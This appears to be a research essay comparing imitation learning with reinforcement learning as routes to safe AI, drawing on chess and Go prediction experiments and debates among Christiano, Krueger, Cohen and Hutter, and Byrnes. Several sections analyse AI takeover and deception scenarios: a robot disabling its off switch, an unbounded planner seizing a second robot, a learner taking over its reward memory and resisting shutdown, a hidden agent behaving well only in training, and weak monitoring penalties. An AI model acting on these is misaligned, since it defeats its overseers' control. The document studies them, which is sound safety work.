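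With the best weight for each group, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for chess players rated about 1100, from 52.4% to 52.9% at 1500, and from 53.2% to 54.3% at 1900. For professional Go players, a similar combination raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the standard error was only about 0.1 points, and the chess gains grew with player strength. One would expect this if stronger players plan further ahead, as Jacob and colleagues suggest. Some settings also won over 90% of games against the same network without search, and still predicted people's moves better than that network did.

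Planning lowered accuracy when the weight gave the search the most freedom to depart from human moves. Accuracy fell to 52.4% at 1900 and 47.4% at 1100, below the networks without search. A planner that optimises only for winning is a poor model of a person who sometimes overlooks things, so an imitator needs both the planner and a model of the player.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) found a smaller benefit with a different program, Allie, whose accuracy across all moves rose from 55.7% to 55.9%. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found a much larger one among elite players. Matilda combines a later Maia network with evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine built to win. Carlson trained two versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without, and compared their average negative log-probability for the human move, the quantity that behaviour cloning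 minimises. The evaluations reduced it by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The largest reduction, 41%, came where Maia's most probable move failed tactically and the player had avoided it.

Carlson's result is relevant here because Maia's modelling of how strength affects play becomes unreliable above a rating of about 2600. Planning therefore helped most where the imitator was outside the range it had learned well. Extra training data doesn't explain this, since the version without Stockfish improved on Maia by only about half a percent. The players also don't seem to have simply memorised engine moves. In Go, search brought almost no benefit in predicting amateurs, but it helped by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for those in 2025, a difference within the margin of error.

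These experiments support the claim about shared ingredients, but they are weaker evidence about new domains. Carlson used elite-level games to train the part of Matilda that combines the two sources, so its training data already included players of that kind. The engineers also supplied the rules of chess and the goal of winning. An imitator in front of a leaking drum has to rely on earlier training for both its model of spills and its idea of what the driver wants.

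### When the expert is mistaken

So far $Q$ has stood for the true consequences of each action, but an expert acts on an estimate of them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model someone who is still learning a task by replacing $Q$ with that person's current estimate, $\hat{Q}_t$:

$$P_t(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta \hat{Q}_t(s,a)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and $t$ marks the time, since the estimate changes with experience. In one example, a recommendation system watches someone try many kinds of films before that person discovers that they like thrillers. An imitator that copied the early choices would choose films as if the person still didn't know their own taste.

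Suppose our driver has never handled cleaning fluid and has the values the wrong way round, with 0 for stopping and 1 for driving on. At $\beta=5$ the driver goes through the spill 99.3% of the time. Taking the driver's most probable action no longer protects the imitator, because that action is wrong. A careless driver with the same belief but $\beta=1$ would stop 27% of the time, so a more reliable driver does worse when the belief is wrong.

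Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that whether the imitator can work out what the driver wants and correct the belief depends on what kind of mistakes the driver makes. They prove that if a person's average loss shrinks towards zero, repeating the person's latest action in each situation does almost as well as the person, apart from a limited loss for each distinct situation. But no method can always recover how much the person values each outcome. If the person's choices follow the formula above and $\hat{Q}_t$ approaches the truth over time, the frequency of each choice reveals those values, up to a fixed normalisation.

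The copying rule can't be used in a new domain, because there is no latest action to repeat. The right action there also depends on the size of the values. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, and a driver always waits rather than take a route with a 50% risk of collision. The driver would do the same whether the penalty for a collision was 50 points or 500. In the new domain, the only route has a 5% risk. If the penalty is 50 points, the expected result of taking the route is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 points, so the robot should go. If the penalty is 500, the expected result is 10 − 25 = −15 points, so it should wait. The reinforcement learner at least received the true penalty whenever it crashed in training, so its network had a chance to learn the size.

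Christiano was wary of letting an imitator pursue the driver's inferred goal instead. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* he distinguishes a liberal learner, which tries to work out the expert's actual goals and may then act quite differently, from a conservative one, which must do at least as well as the expert by every standard in a large class. He was unwilling to trust inferred values to judge behaviour very unlike the expert's, so he worked with the conservative kind. He noted that this requires a person who can already do the task in substantially the same way.

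### The conditions for parity

The reinforcement learner is also handicapped, because it carries only its trained policy into the new domain, where the scoring rule and the driver are both absent. Christiano's wording makes this easy to miss, since a learner that works out how to "behave to receive rewards" sounds as though it still has the scoring rule. A planning program with a correct cost function is in a better position, and so is an imitator with a planner and a correct account of what its expert wants.

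In the two-action example, suppose that each learner has an 80% chance of having learned enough about spills to rank stopping above driving on, and otherwise ranks them the wrong way round. The reinforcement learner takes the action it ranks higher, so it is right 80% of the time. The imitator correctly assumes that the driver knows which action is better, and samples its own action from the probabilities it predicts for the driver. It is right 79.6% of the time at $\beta=5$ and 64% at $\beta=1$. If it takes the most probable action instead, it is right 80% of the time at either value of $\beta$.

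This near-equality depends on the expert being competent in the new domain and wanting what the reward measures. Even a perfect imitator of the driver who had the values reversed would be right only 0.7% of the time.

The reply also depends on a learner that can plan. The strongest of the early Maia networks, which played without search, imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 but was weaker than they were, except in bullet chess, where people have so little time that they rely mostly on intuition. A network that reacts without planning can keep up with an expert who does the same, but tends to fall behind one who thinks ahead. If only the reinforcement learner could search, the comparison would become a test of search.

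The final condition is that neither learner has practised in the new domain. Christiano's claim is most plausible when all these conditions hold, and even then the 80% in the example is an assumption. Only experiments can settle whether the two kinds of training give a network an equally good understanding of unfamiliar situations.

### Christiano's concession about efficiency

In a separate exchange, someone asked Christiano whether act-based agents would lose out to other AI systems because they depend on people and lack full autonomy. He saw no reason why an approval-directed agent should be at a serious disadvantage compared with a reinforcement learner, but thought an imitation learner would be by default. He didn't explain why in that comment, but elsewhere he wrote that the key problem with mimicry is that learning to imitate is often harder than achieving the goal by other means.

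The concession is compatible with his reply to the warehouse critic, but it narrows what that reply can establish. The concession was about how well the systems compete in general, while the reply was only about whether imitation makes it harder to generalise. The reply also covered both what the expert would do and what the expert would approve of, which are different tasks in the model of a fallible expert. Predicting the driver exactly requires knowing the value of $\beta$, the size of each gap and any odd habits, while an approval-directed agent needs to know only which action the overseer would rate highest.

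An approval-directed agent also learns from a score, as a reinforcement learner does, so the extra cost lies mainly in obtaining the overseer's ratings. Christiano proposed a way to keep that cost low. Let $R$ be a cheap automatic reward, $A$ the overseer's careful rating and $\varepsilon$ the small fraction of trials that the overseer examines. The agent receives $R$ in every trial and an additional $(A-R)/\varepsilon$ in the examined ones, so its average reward is

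$$R+\varepsilon\cdot\frac{A-R}{\varepsilon}=A$$

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery that the overseer would rate at 4, because the box blocks a fire exit. If the overseer examines one trial in 100, the correction in that trial is −600 points, which averages −6 per trial and brings the average reward down to 4. Such rare, large corrections make training noisy, so the method works best when the uncorrected reward is close to the overseer's rating.

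## The claim that an imitator which generalises becomes goal-directed

In his reply to the warehouse critic, Christiano allows an imitator to plan. Some critics accept that an imitator that plans could handle new domains, but object that it would then be much the same as the goal-directed machines designers hoped to avoid.

The objection came up in an online discussion of whether people will build goal-directed agents. The researcher who opened the discussion had suggested imitation as a way to make an agent that isn't goal-directed. A commenter replied that a machine imitating someone who pursues goals seemingly has to perform the same sort of computation as that person to predict what they will do in a novel situation. The commenter could see no other way to predict this correctly, and thought an imitator that couldn't generalise would be more like a tool than an agent.

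Suppose a flood closes one of the two doors of warehouse 201, and the company's records include no case of a planner dealing with a closed door. To predict where the current planner will send the heavy goods, the imitator has to work out which arrangement would serve her aims with only one door. It therefore needs some representation of her aims and some way of finding plans that meet them.

The commenter's argument is too strong for easier tasks, since the Maia networks predicted many chess moves without search. But it is probably right about work like the planner's, where the best action depends on consequences several steps ahead.

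### Planning for someone else's goal

The researcher replied that it matters whose goal the machine pursues. Suppose an assistant works towards X because the person it helps wants X. If she turns to Y and the assistant does too, it was directed at whatever she wanted rather than at X itself. The researcher admitted that "goal-directed" might be the wrong term for what such an assistant lacks, and gave two alternatives, "pursues the usual instrumental subgoals" and "pursues a goal that isn't defined in terms of someone else's goal".

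A machine that wants shipments for their own sake has a reason to avoid shutdown. The researcher pointed to a simple model, the off-switch game, in which a machine serving someone else's preferences can lack that reason. Let $U$ be the value to the supervisor of the robot's plan, which she knows and the robot doesn't. If the robot leaves the switch within her reach, she stops it whenever $U$ is negative, so it can expect

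$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do if it chooses without her between going ahead and switching itself off. If $U$ is equally likely to be 10 or −20, going ahead is worth −5 on average, switching off is worth 0, and letting her decide is worth 5 on average.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that $U$ is 10, since it then expects 10 whether or not she can intervene. If she also stops good plans by mistake 10% of the time, the robot expects only 9 from leaving the switch alone and has a reason to disable it. So the result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the supervisor's judgement. It also assumes that the robot aims to satisfy her preferences, an aim the cloning formula doesn't include.

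An ordinary imitator may still have some instrumental subgoals, because people do. The researcher agreed that an imitator which has seen someone acquire resources will acquire them in the same way, but didn't expect it to add subgoals of its own. If the imitator met a new kind of resource, it would take the resource if it was confident enough that the person would, and otherwise look for more evidence.

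The commenter then asked what would make the assistant switch from X to Y. If a developer trains a network on recordings of someone pursuing X and then freezes its weights, the network will probably keep pursuing X after the person has switched to Y, unless it also learned how she decides to switch. The researcher accepted this and explained that he or she had been assuming a system that keeps learning from the person. An imitator trained in today's usual way would extrapolate somehow, and might take the new resource, leave it alone, or burn it so that nobody could have it.

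This is a large concession about new domains. The robot alone with a leaking drum has only its trained weights, so it can't see that its driver has changed her mind or ask what she would do. The reassuring version of the argument holds only if the robot has a link to her, or if its network has learned how she chooses goals as well as which goals she had.

### As goal-directed as the person

Another reply in the same discussion was that an imitator of people is only as goal-directed as people are. A planner who wants low costs also goes home at six, gets bored and sometimes settles for the first floor plan that seems good enough. A more capable imitator should only get better at predicting this planner as she is now, whereas she would get better at achieving her own aims if she became more capable.

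A comment on a post by gwern, a writer on AI, treats the difference as one of degree. A model fitted to recorded behaviour has to simulate people pursuing goals and everything else they might do. Repeatedly reinforcing the model's own best attempts trades some of this variety for quality and makes the model more goal-directed. For instance, if 70 of 100 recorded workers head straight for the next order and 30 stop to chat, a cloned policy that samples its actions will stop to chat 30% of the time. Rewarding completed orders would train the model not to stop.

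The human limit applies to each copy separately. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online proposal to use human imitations to prevent the creation of dangerous AI, relied on running very many of them at much faster than human speed. A thousand tireless copies of a moderately ambitious planner could achieve far more than she could, even if none of them had a goal that she lacked.

### Krueger's argument from simplicity

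Training might also produce a planner that differs from the person in a dangerous way. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) assumes that a flexible model biased towards simple explanations will learn roughly the process behind human decisions, including planning. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it might carry out planning that doesn't match human aims and has instrumental goals. Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited period and an imitator that learns to plan in the same way but without the limit.

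A missing time limit can change what a planner does. Suppose a robot delivers 10 boxes an hour but could stop delivering for 10 hours to gain control of a second robot, after which the pair would deliver 20 an hour. Over $h$ hours, with $h$ at least 10, it delivers $10h$ boxes if it simply works and $20(h-10)$ if it takes over the second robot first. The takeover results in more deliveries only when $h$ is more than 20. A driver who plans for an 8-hour shift would therefore not attempt it, but a planner with the same goal and no end to its shift would start at once.

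Krueger later explained that he was worried about superhuman planning, which he thought most reasonable measures of simplicity would favour over human planning. For example, "maximise deliveries" is a shorter description than "maximise deliveries until six o'clock, consider about four options and slow down after lunch". In their paper on the safety of imitation, Cohen and Hutter restate the idea by saying that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would".

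In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger faced the objection that the data would rule out such a planner. If people had been planning in a way that leads to seizing power, they would have seized it, and the records contain no example of this. A Bayesian learner would therefore discard the hypothesis immediately.

Bayes' rule also shows when this answer works. Suppose optimal planning takes $k$ fewer bits to describe than human-like planning, and the learner halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit. After decisions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the odds are

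$$\frac{P(\text{optimal}\mid D)}{P(\text{human-like}\mid D)}=2^{k}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(a_i\mid s_i,\text{optimal})}{P(a_i\mid s_i,\text{human-like})}$$

If $k=100$, the prior odds favour the optimal planner by $2^{100}$ to 1. But 100 decisions that are each half as probable under optimal planning as under human-like planning make the odds even, and 200 reverse them. Large datasets contain millions of decisions, so simplicity alone is a weak advantage.

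Decisions on which the two planners agree contribute a factor of 1 and change nothing. If the driver never had a chance to control a second robot, the recordings contain no direct evidence about what she would do with one. They probably contain indirect evidence, because a planner with no time limit would also stop to clear aisles and service its wheels whenever that would help next month, and the driver doesn't. The danger Krueger describes is therefore greatest when the recordings are so narrow that a limited planner and an unlimited one would act alike in them.

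Krueger called the objection "a very good argument" but said he had in mind a neural network rather than an ideal Bayesian learner. Such a network might learn to plan in an "aha" moment and only later learn the limits of human planning, and the period in between would be dangerous. That seems possible, but during ordinary cloning the network only makes predictions, which a program compares with a log. The network could do harm in that period only if it had a way to affect the world during training, or if a developer stopped training too early.

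A commenter on Krueger's post suggested another safeguard, a second network (the "judge") trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the person's. Even a fairly simple judge should detect an imitator trying to take over the laboratory violently, if the person had never done so. The commenter recognised that subtler plans would be harder to detect and that the judge might have to examine the imitator's internal workings. Krueger didn't expect such a reliable judge to be available in time for the systems he was worried about. He was also unsure how serious the problem he had raised was, since small errors in copying might be harmless and designers might be able to choose models that can't easily represent planning.

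### Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitators

Cohen and Hutter, writing in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, first argue that an advanced imitator will probably not take control of humanity and let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise needs a careful argument at every step.

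They give Krueger two answers. The first is that a predictor fits one model to its whole dataset. It would be oddly cumbersome for that model to have people acting like people in most situations but planning optimally for goals X, Y and Z in situations A, B and C. Only a dataset made up entirely of optimal actions would avoid this awkwardness, and people can't generally recognise optimal actions.

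Cohen and Hutter also reply that the argument uses two different ideas of competence. People who agonise over the wording of a paper for hours, or make ever smaller computer chips, are working very hard towards a goal, but their behaviour is easy to distinguish from that of a planner that would first take over the world to ensure success. If explaining the data as human behaviour requires only a small change from explaining it as optimal planning, and fits the data better, they expect an advanced learner to make that change.

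Cohen and Hutter also reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who pointed out that a machine able to simulate someone's means-end reasoning must contain something that can do such reasoning. They take his worry to be that this part of the machine would discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. They answer that predicting people requires only the human kind of reasoning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy.

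Their more basic answer is that a planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and only returns a plan. Suppose its goal is to manufacture computers, and its available actions are keystrokes that send emails and draw on a bank account. It can return an excellent sequence of keystrokes without producing any computers, because something else would have to send the emails. The plan would take effect by itself only if the subroutine's available actions were the memory values it writes when it returns its answer, and simulating a person's reasoning does not give it the task of planning over those actions.

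This answers the worry that a subroutine might break free, but an imitator's output still affects the world. If the planner would move the best-selling goods, the imitator predicts that she would, and staff then move them. The simulated plan has an effect because it looks like something the person would do. Cohen and Hutter thus give a good reason to expect plans that serve the person's goals, but they don't show that the combined system has no goals. An imitator of a ruthless planner would produce ruthless plans.

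The paper has four other targets. Yudkowsky argues that whatever directs a predictor's attention would seek power to improve its predictions. Christiano argues that a predictor might come to believe that imagined beings were feeding it its data. Gwern Branwen tells a story about a model that acts out a tale about a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model might behave well during training in order to protect a hidden goal.

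### Predicting people where there are no data

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument depends on what "advanced" means. The conclusion follows almost immediately if an advanced imitator predicts people correctly even in situations nobody has recorded. But "advanced" could also mean that the imitator fits the recordings closely, and the corridor robot example shows why that isn't enough.

Matthew Barnett made a related criticism in a 2024 reply to Cohen and Hutter. He agreed that imitation is probably safe but thought they had mistaken people's inability to take control of humanity for unwillingness. Nobody has had that power, he argued, so we have "zero data" on what someone would do with it. He expected imitators to be safe mainly because he doubted imitation would make them powerful enough to take control.

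Vasco Grilo defended the paper in the same exchange. He argued that wealth brings diminishing returns, so someone given 10 million dollars would have little reason to take large risks to turn it into 10 trillion. People also tend to gain power gradually, and a good imitator would detect that a sudden rise is atypical of them. Barnett replied that people gain power slowly because of limits on what they can do, so the slowness is weak evidence about what they want. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, assuming they could get it and spend it freely.

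If Barnett's guess is right, it matters how the imitator handles differences between people. Suppose a company runs 20 copies, and each independently imitates someone drawn at random from a population in which 10% would seize such wealth. The chance that at least one copy would try is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If every copy instead took the most common action, none would try. Geoffrey Miller raised a more direct worry, that someone might choose to build an imitator of people who want mass death. Grilo answered that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models.

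It is easier to argue that an imitator wouldn't cause extinction than that it wouldn't become a tyrant. An imitator doesn't need precise data about people with total power to predict that hardly any of them would kill everyone, including their own families, because care for at least some other people appears in almost every kind of record. *Just Imitate Humans?* makes a similar point: modelling someone as wholly indifferent to human life would be a far larger error than getting their values slightly wrong. This supports Cohen and Hutter's narrow conclusion, but it gives much less support to the idea that an imitator would use unfamiliar power as a decent person would, partly because we don't know how a decent person would use it.

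A formal guarantee would be better than such estimates. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves bounds on an imitator's errors in very general environments that never reset, but its imitator can hand decisions back to the person it copies. Without that help, even an ideal predictor in an unfamiliar situation must spread its probability over many actions, including some the person would never take.

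This uncertainty becomes dangerous when developers use the imitator to restrain another system. A common method is to penalise a reinforcement learner for moving away from a model that only predicts. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that staying close to a Bayesian imitator of a trusted policy does not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learner. If the learner takes an action with certainty, the standard penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the predictor's probability for that action. Suppose a trusted driver would go through a chemical spill once in a billion times, but an unsure imitator of the driver assigns a probability of one in a hundred. The penalty for driving through is 20.7 using the driver's true probability, but only 4.6 using the imitator's. A learner that gains 10 points by driving through will refrain under the first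 penalty but not the second.

### Does a planner need ends of its own?

The critics have good reason to say that a capable imitator may contain planning, but it is harder to show that the planning part would have goals of its own. In another discussion, a researcher gave the example of Google Maps, which plans a route to the driver's destination without pursuing instrumental subgoals such as acquiring more roads.

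A second researcher objected that Google Maps works only within a map someone gave it. A generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world, and it will learn from any sufficiently detailed model that resources help with almost any goal. The researcher also didn't think it would be much safer to have a person carry out the plans. A person who follows a plan without understanding it is effectively an extension of the machine, and might as well let the machine carry out any plan they do understand.

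That is a good reason to worry about plans that include gaining resources, but it doesn't give the system a goal of its own. A detailed model of the world may show that a second warehouse would help the planner, but an imitator would propose acquiring it only if it predicted that she would do so.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would tend to remove a part of the imitator that had its own goals. They consider a hidden agent that chooses whether to let an accurate imitation of a person through to the output, and behaves well during training by always doing so. A fixed "yes" would produce the same output, so nothing in training would preserve the agent's ability to choose. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists on audio recordings. If developers keep training it on pictures alone, it will get worse at identifying the artists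 as its weights adapt to the pictures. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues had claimed only that such an agent might emerge, and were mainly discussing reinforcement learners.

Reinforcement learning raises the same question about goals. The researcher who began the exchange about imitation observed that current reinforcement learners tend to repeat behaviour that worked before, which doesn't look much like searching for the best action. Training is also usually split into separate episodes, so it would select against a policy that gave up reward in one episode to save money for the next. A commenter objected that a network that had learned to value money might not have learned to stop valuing it when the episode ended.

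*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a reinforcement learner becomes more dangerous as it understands more. A trained bear cub does tricks for fish, but a grown bear may realise that it can just take the fish. Similarly, a reinforcement learner that understood its own training might conclude that every past success had put a high number in a computer's memory, and try to control that memory directly. To keep control, it would also have to stop people from switching it off. The argument assumes that the system generalises from its training by pursuing reward. An imitator might also generalise badly, but it was not trained with a reward that it could learn to seize.

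### Whether imitators could compete

The researcher who objected to the Google Maps example also thought that safer imitators would lose to machines built to plan. The researcher argued that emulating people accurately takes a lot of computation, which puts a system that learns to plan this way at a disadvantage to one that is intrinsically goal-directed. If a machine can gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before machines can emulate people quickly and for long periods, imitators will come too late to help. Even if they come in time, the researcher expected a rival with its own goals to win if someone released it before defences were ready.

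Participants in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* disagreed about the size of this penalty. The proposal's author thought the two kinds of learner had about equally hard tasks, because a reinforcement learner has to model a world that includes people, and an imitator has to model people who have their own model of the world. A critic replied that a reinforcement learner can ignore any human detail that doesn't affect its goal, whereas an imitator may waste effort modelling people's irrelevant biases and stray memories. The author conceded the point for chess, and to a lesser extent for driving, but argued that any machine trying to take over the world would also need a good model of how people think strategically.

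An imitator has a more lasting handicap in the critic's example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away access. A reinforcement learner can model the target directly, but an imitator models a person who is guessing how the target will react, so even a perfect copy inherits that person's mistakes about the target.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also judged imitation unlikely to compete in the longer term, partly because people's actions show little of the intuition and planning behind them. It suggested that imitators might still serve as research assistants and help with other work on alignment.

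Developers have since partly confirmed this forecast by moving beyond pure imitation in their leading models. Cohen and colleagues describe all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners trained to stay close to a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitators more lightly than long-term planners, but this advice covers few of the leading systems, because a reinforcement learner built on a safe predictive model isn't automatically safe.

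## The claim that imitation cannot copy an expert's ability to learn

Suppose the warehouse starts to store chemicals, which neither the driver nor the robot has handled before. On the first morning the driver is slow and makes mistakes. After three weeks she knows which drums tend to leak and how spills spread, and she works quite differently. An imitator only needs a model of her as she is at the start to predict her first morning, but to predict her fourth week it also has to work out what she would learn in the first three.

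Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera and a physicist by training, argued in March 2026 that today's imitators can't make the second kind of prediction. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and even as he would be after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that its training text covers. But he doesn't think it can imitate how Joe learns well enough to follow him through years of work in a field absent from the training data. Byrnes didn't conclude from this that language models are stupid or that they can't become superintelligent.

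### Weights, activations and the context window

A network has weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and activations, the temporary numbers it computes layer by layer from the weights and a particular input. A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) per pass through its layers and adds it to the text before the next pass.

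A model's weights are frozen in ordinary use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence and notes that most current AI systems lack it. After discussing a topic with someone, a model will usually remember nothing of it in their next conversation.

A learning algorithm, by contrast, changes the weights in many small steps:

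$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ measures the network's error, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so a program can't take all the steps at once.

Byrnes's standard examples of continual learning are the human brain, AlphaZero (a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess) and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari video games by trial and error. Both programs started with random weights and found strategies nobody had shown them. He thinks that longer context windows and better notes mainly help a model keep track of information. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the expert work they might be able to do after 20 years in a field.

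### Copying a learner

Byrnes imagines an imitator that watches a deep Q-network learn the game Breakout over a million rounds, from random play to skilled play. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play. It may copy the skill it saw, but Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving for another 10 million moves until it plays better than its teacher ever did. The teacher improved by changing its weights, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations.

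An ideal imitator could copy an expert's ability to learn. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, would eventually identify the expert's learning algorithm and run it, but it needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can only find the closest match to that algorithm among the functions the network's fixed layers can compute.

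A commenter argued that the number of learning steps a transformer can carry out in one pass is at most proportional to its number of layers, however long its context window. If each layer simulates one step and each step removes 1% of the remaining error, 100 layers leave 37% of the error (0.99¹⁰⁰), while a learner that takes 1,000 steps leaves 0.004%. In a problem this simple, a network could skip the steps and compute the answer directly. The limit matters most when no such shortcut exists, as in games where a player has to master one stage before seeing the next.

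Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few weight updates, and another commenter reported a small success with a simple learning rule. The rule chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts by picking the machine $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the machine's average payout so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has tried it, $t$ is the total number of plays, and $c$ sets how strongly the rule favours machines it knows little about. With $c=1$, a machine that averages 0.6 over 40 plays scores 0.91, and one that averages 0.5 over 10 plays scores 1.13, so the rule tries the second. The commenter trained a small network to imitate this rule over 50 plays, and it continued to learn successfully up to the 100th. Imitation can therefore copy some kinds of learning. But this rule has to remember only two numbers per machine,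 while a deep Q-network has hundreds of thousands of weights.

Researchers have also trained larger networks on the complete learning histories of reinforcement learners. Byrnes objected that these studies don't separate learning how to learn from learning what the teacher learned. Someone who has watched a friend spend an hour finding an enemy's weak point in a video game can win within minutes, but has only learned where the weak point is. He suggested ending the recordings before the teacher reaches its best performance, then checking whether the imitator does better than anything in them. A commenter who had offered one such study as a counterexample conceded that its graph didn't show this, but still thought that related work had found some adaptation to quite different tasks.

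### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's best-known example concerns linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (grids of numbers that transform vectors). Developers would remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training text. They would then put several textbooks on the subject in the model's context window and ask it questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly expects the model to fail.

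His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. For example, a textbook may say that $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ if $Mv=\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, which means that $M$ stretches $v$ without turning it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\end{pmatrix}=3\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is easy for a student who can already multiply a matrix by a vector, but it means nothing to one who has never heard of a matrix. A network can process many sentences in parallel, but Byrnes argues that it has to understand matrices in its earlier layers before it can understand eigenvectors in later ones, and that it has too few layers to work through the whole subject this way. On the next pass it starts again with the same weights. A human student would need weeks, but her brain would change as she studied, so by the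 fourth week she would understand a page that baffled her in the first.

Nobody has run this experiment. Byrnes cites indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies spend on training data each year and the trouble models have with unusual private software made of many interrelated parts. This evidence fits his prediction, but also the milder view that models learn less well from context than from training.

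One critic worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out a model that could do eight hours of programming on unfamiliar software. Byrnes replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of continuous reading, could do such work by recombining familiar ideas, without any real learning. But if every success counts as recombination, no success could refute him. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because it specifies in advance what the model doesn't know.

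### Notes in place of changed weights

The main reply is that a model can use many passes to understand a textbook. It can turn a result from its last layer into text, which becomes input to its first layer on the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can perform up to a million layers of computation in sequence. The commenter who made this reply suggested that a model could write itself a clear explanation of matrices and form useful activations as it read the explanation back. Later passes could then use those activations much as they use weights.

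Byrnes answered that this only makes the textbook longer. The books already explain matrices, and the model still has a single pass to make sense of the books and its notes before it writes the next token. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors that quickly to a network with no linear algebra in its weights.

The commenter thought reinforcement learning could help by training a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several, and notice when one hasn't worked. The commenter accepted that current models are bad at this and that the training would be inefficient, but thought automating AI research would require much less new learning than inventing linear algebra did, since the relevant mathematics already exists.

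Byrnes grants that a model with notes could in principle do any computation, as a clerk can follow instructions without understanding them. His objection is about what is practical, which the number of layers alone doesn't determine. The notes also have limited capacity. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 17$ bits, so 10,000 tokens carry at most about 166,000 bits. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can store 16 billion bits. But a short explanation can be enough for a reader with the right background, and the two sides disagree about how much background a trained model has.

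If notes can work, reinforcement learning has an advantage in teaching a model to write them, because it can reward whichever notes lead to a correct answer. Imitation needs examples of useful notes, and people seldom write down how their understanding changed.

### Learning by repeated retraining

Another proposal is to alternate between learning in context and updating the weights. The robot could record what it learned about spills during the day, and a program could train its network on those records overnight. A commenter pointed to a faster method that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of weight changes. Another commenter observed that developers already do something similar, but more slowly, when they use what they learn from one model's failures to train the next.

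Byrnes replied that such a system might work, but that its continual learning would come from the outer training loop (the code that gathers records and updates the weights), not from imitation. He also doubted that a closed group of language models could add useful new concepts to their own weights this way.

A critic thought imitation could play a larger part in giving a system a person's ability to learn. If a system can change its weights as it works, its designers could use imitation to adjust how it changes them until it learns as that person does. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle, if the designers had already written a family of learning algorithms that included the person's.

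The argument is partly about what to call such a system, since the overnight program might itself use the cloning formula, with the robot's records as the text to reproduce. A bigger problem is how the system chooses which records to learn from. The cloning formula would train it to reproduce wrong notes about spills as well as right ones, so something else has to check the notes against what happened or a knowledgeable person's judgement.

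### Frozen reinforcement learners have the same limit

Byrnes presented his argument as one about imitation, but most of it applies to any network with frozen weights. A commenter said the limit would remain even if God had set the weights. Byrnes himself thinks that no training method, including reinforcement learning, can put a large-scale learning algorithm inside a frozen network.

| | Weights frozen in the new domain | Weights still changing there |
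|---|---|---|
| Imitator | It has only its activations and notes | It needs someone to copy, or records worth learning from |
| Reinforcement learner | It has only its activations and notes | It needs a score for its attempts |

The argument therefore does not refute Christiano's claim that the two learners are roughly equal when both are frozen. It is a reason not to use either kind of frozen learner for work that takes a person months to learn. When both can keep training, the reinforcement learner can improve without an expert, but the imitator needs one to copy, and a driver who is new to chemicals does little worth copying in her first week.

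### The case for learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level but probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas, because new theorems and technologies aren't in any existing record. They argue that an agent should instead keep learning from what happens when it acts.

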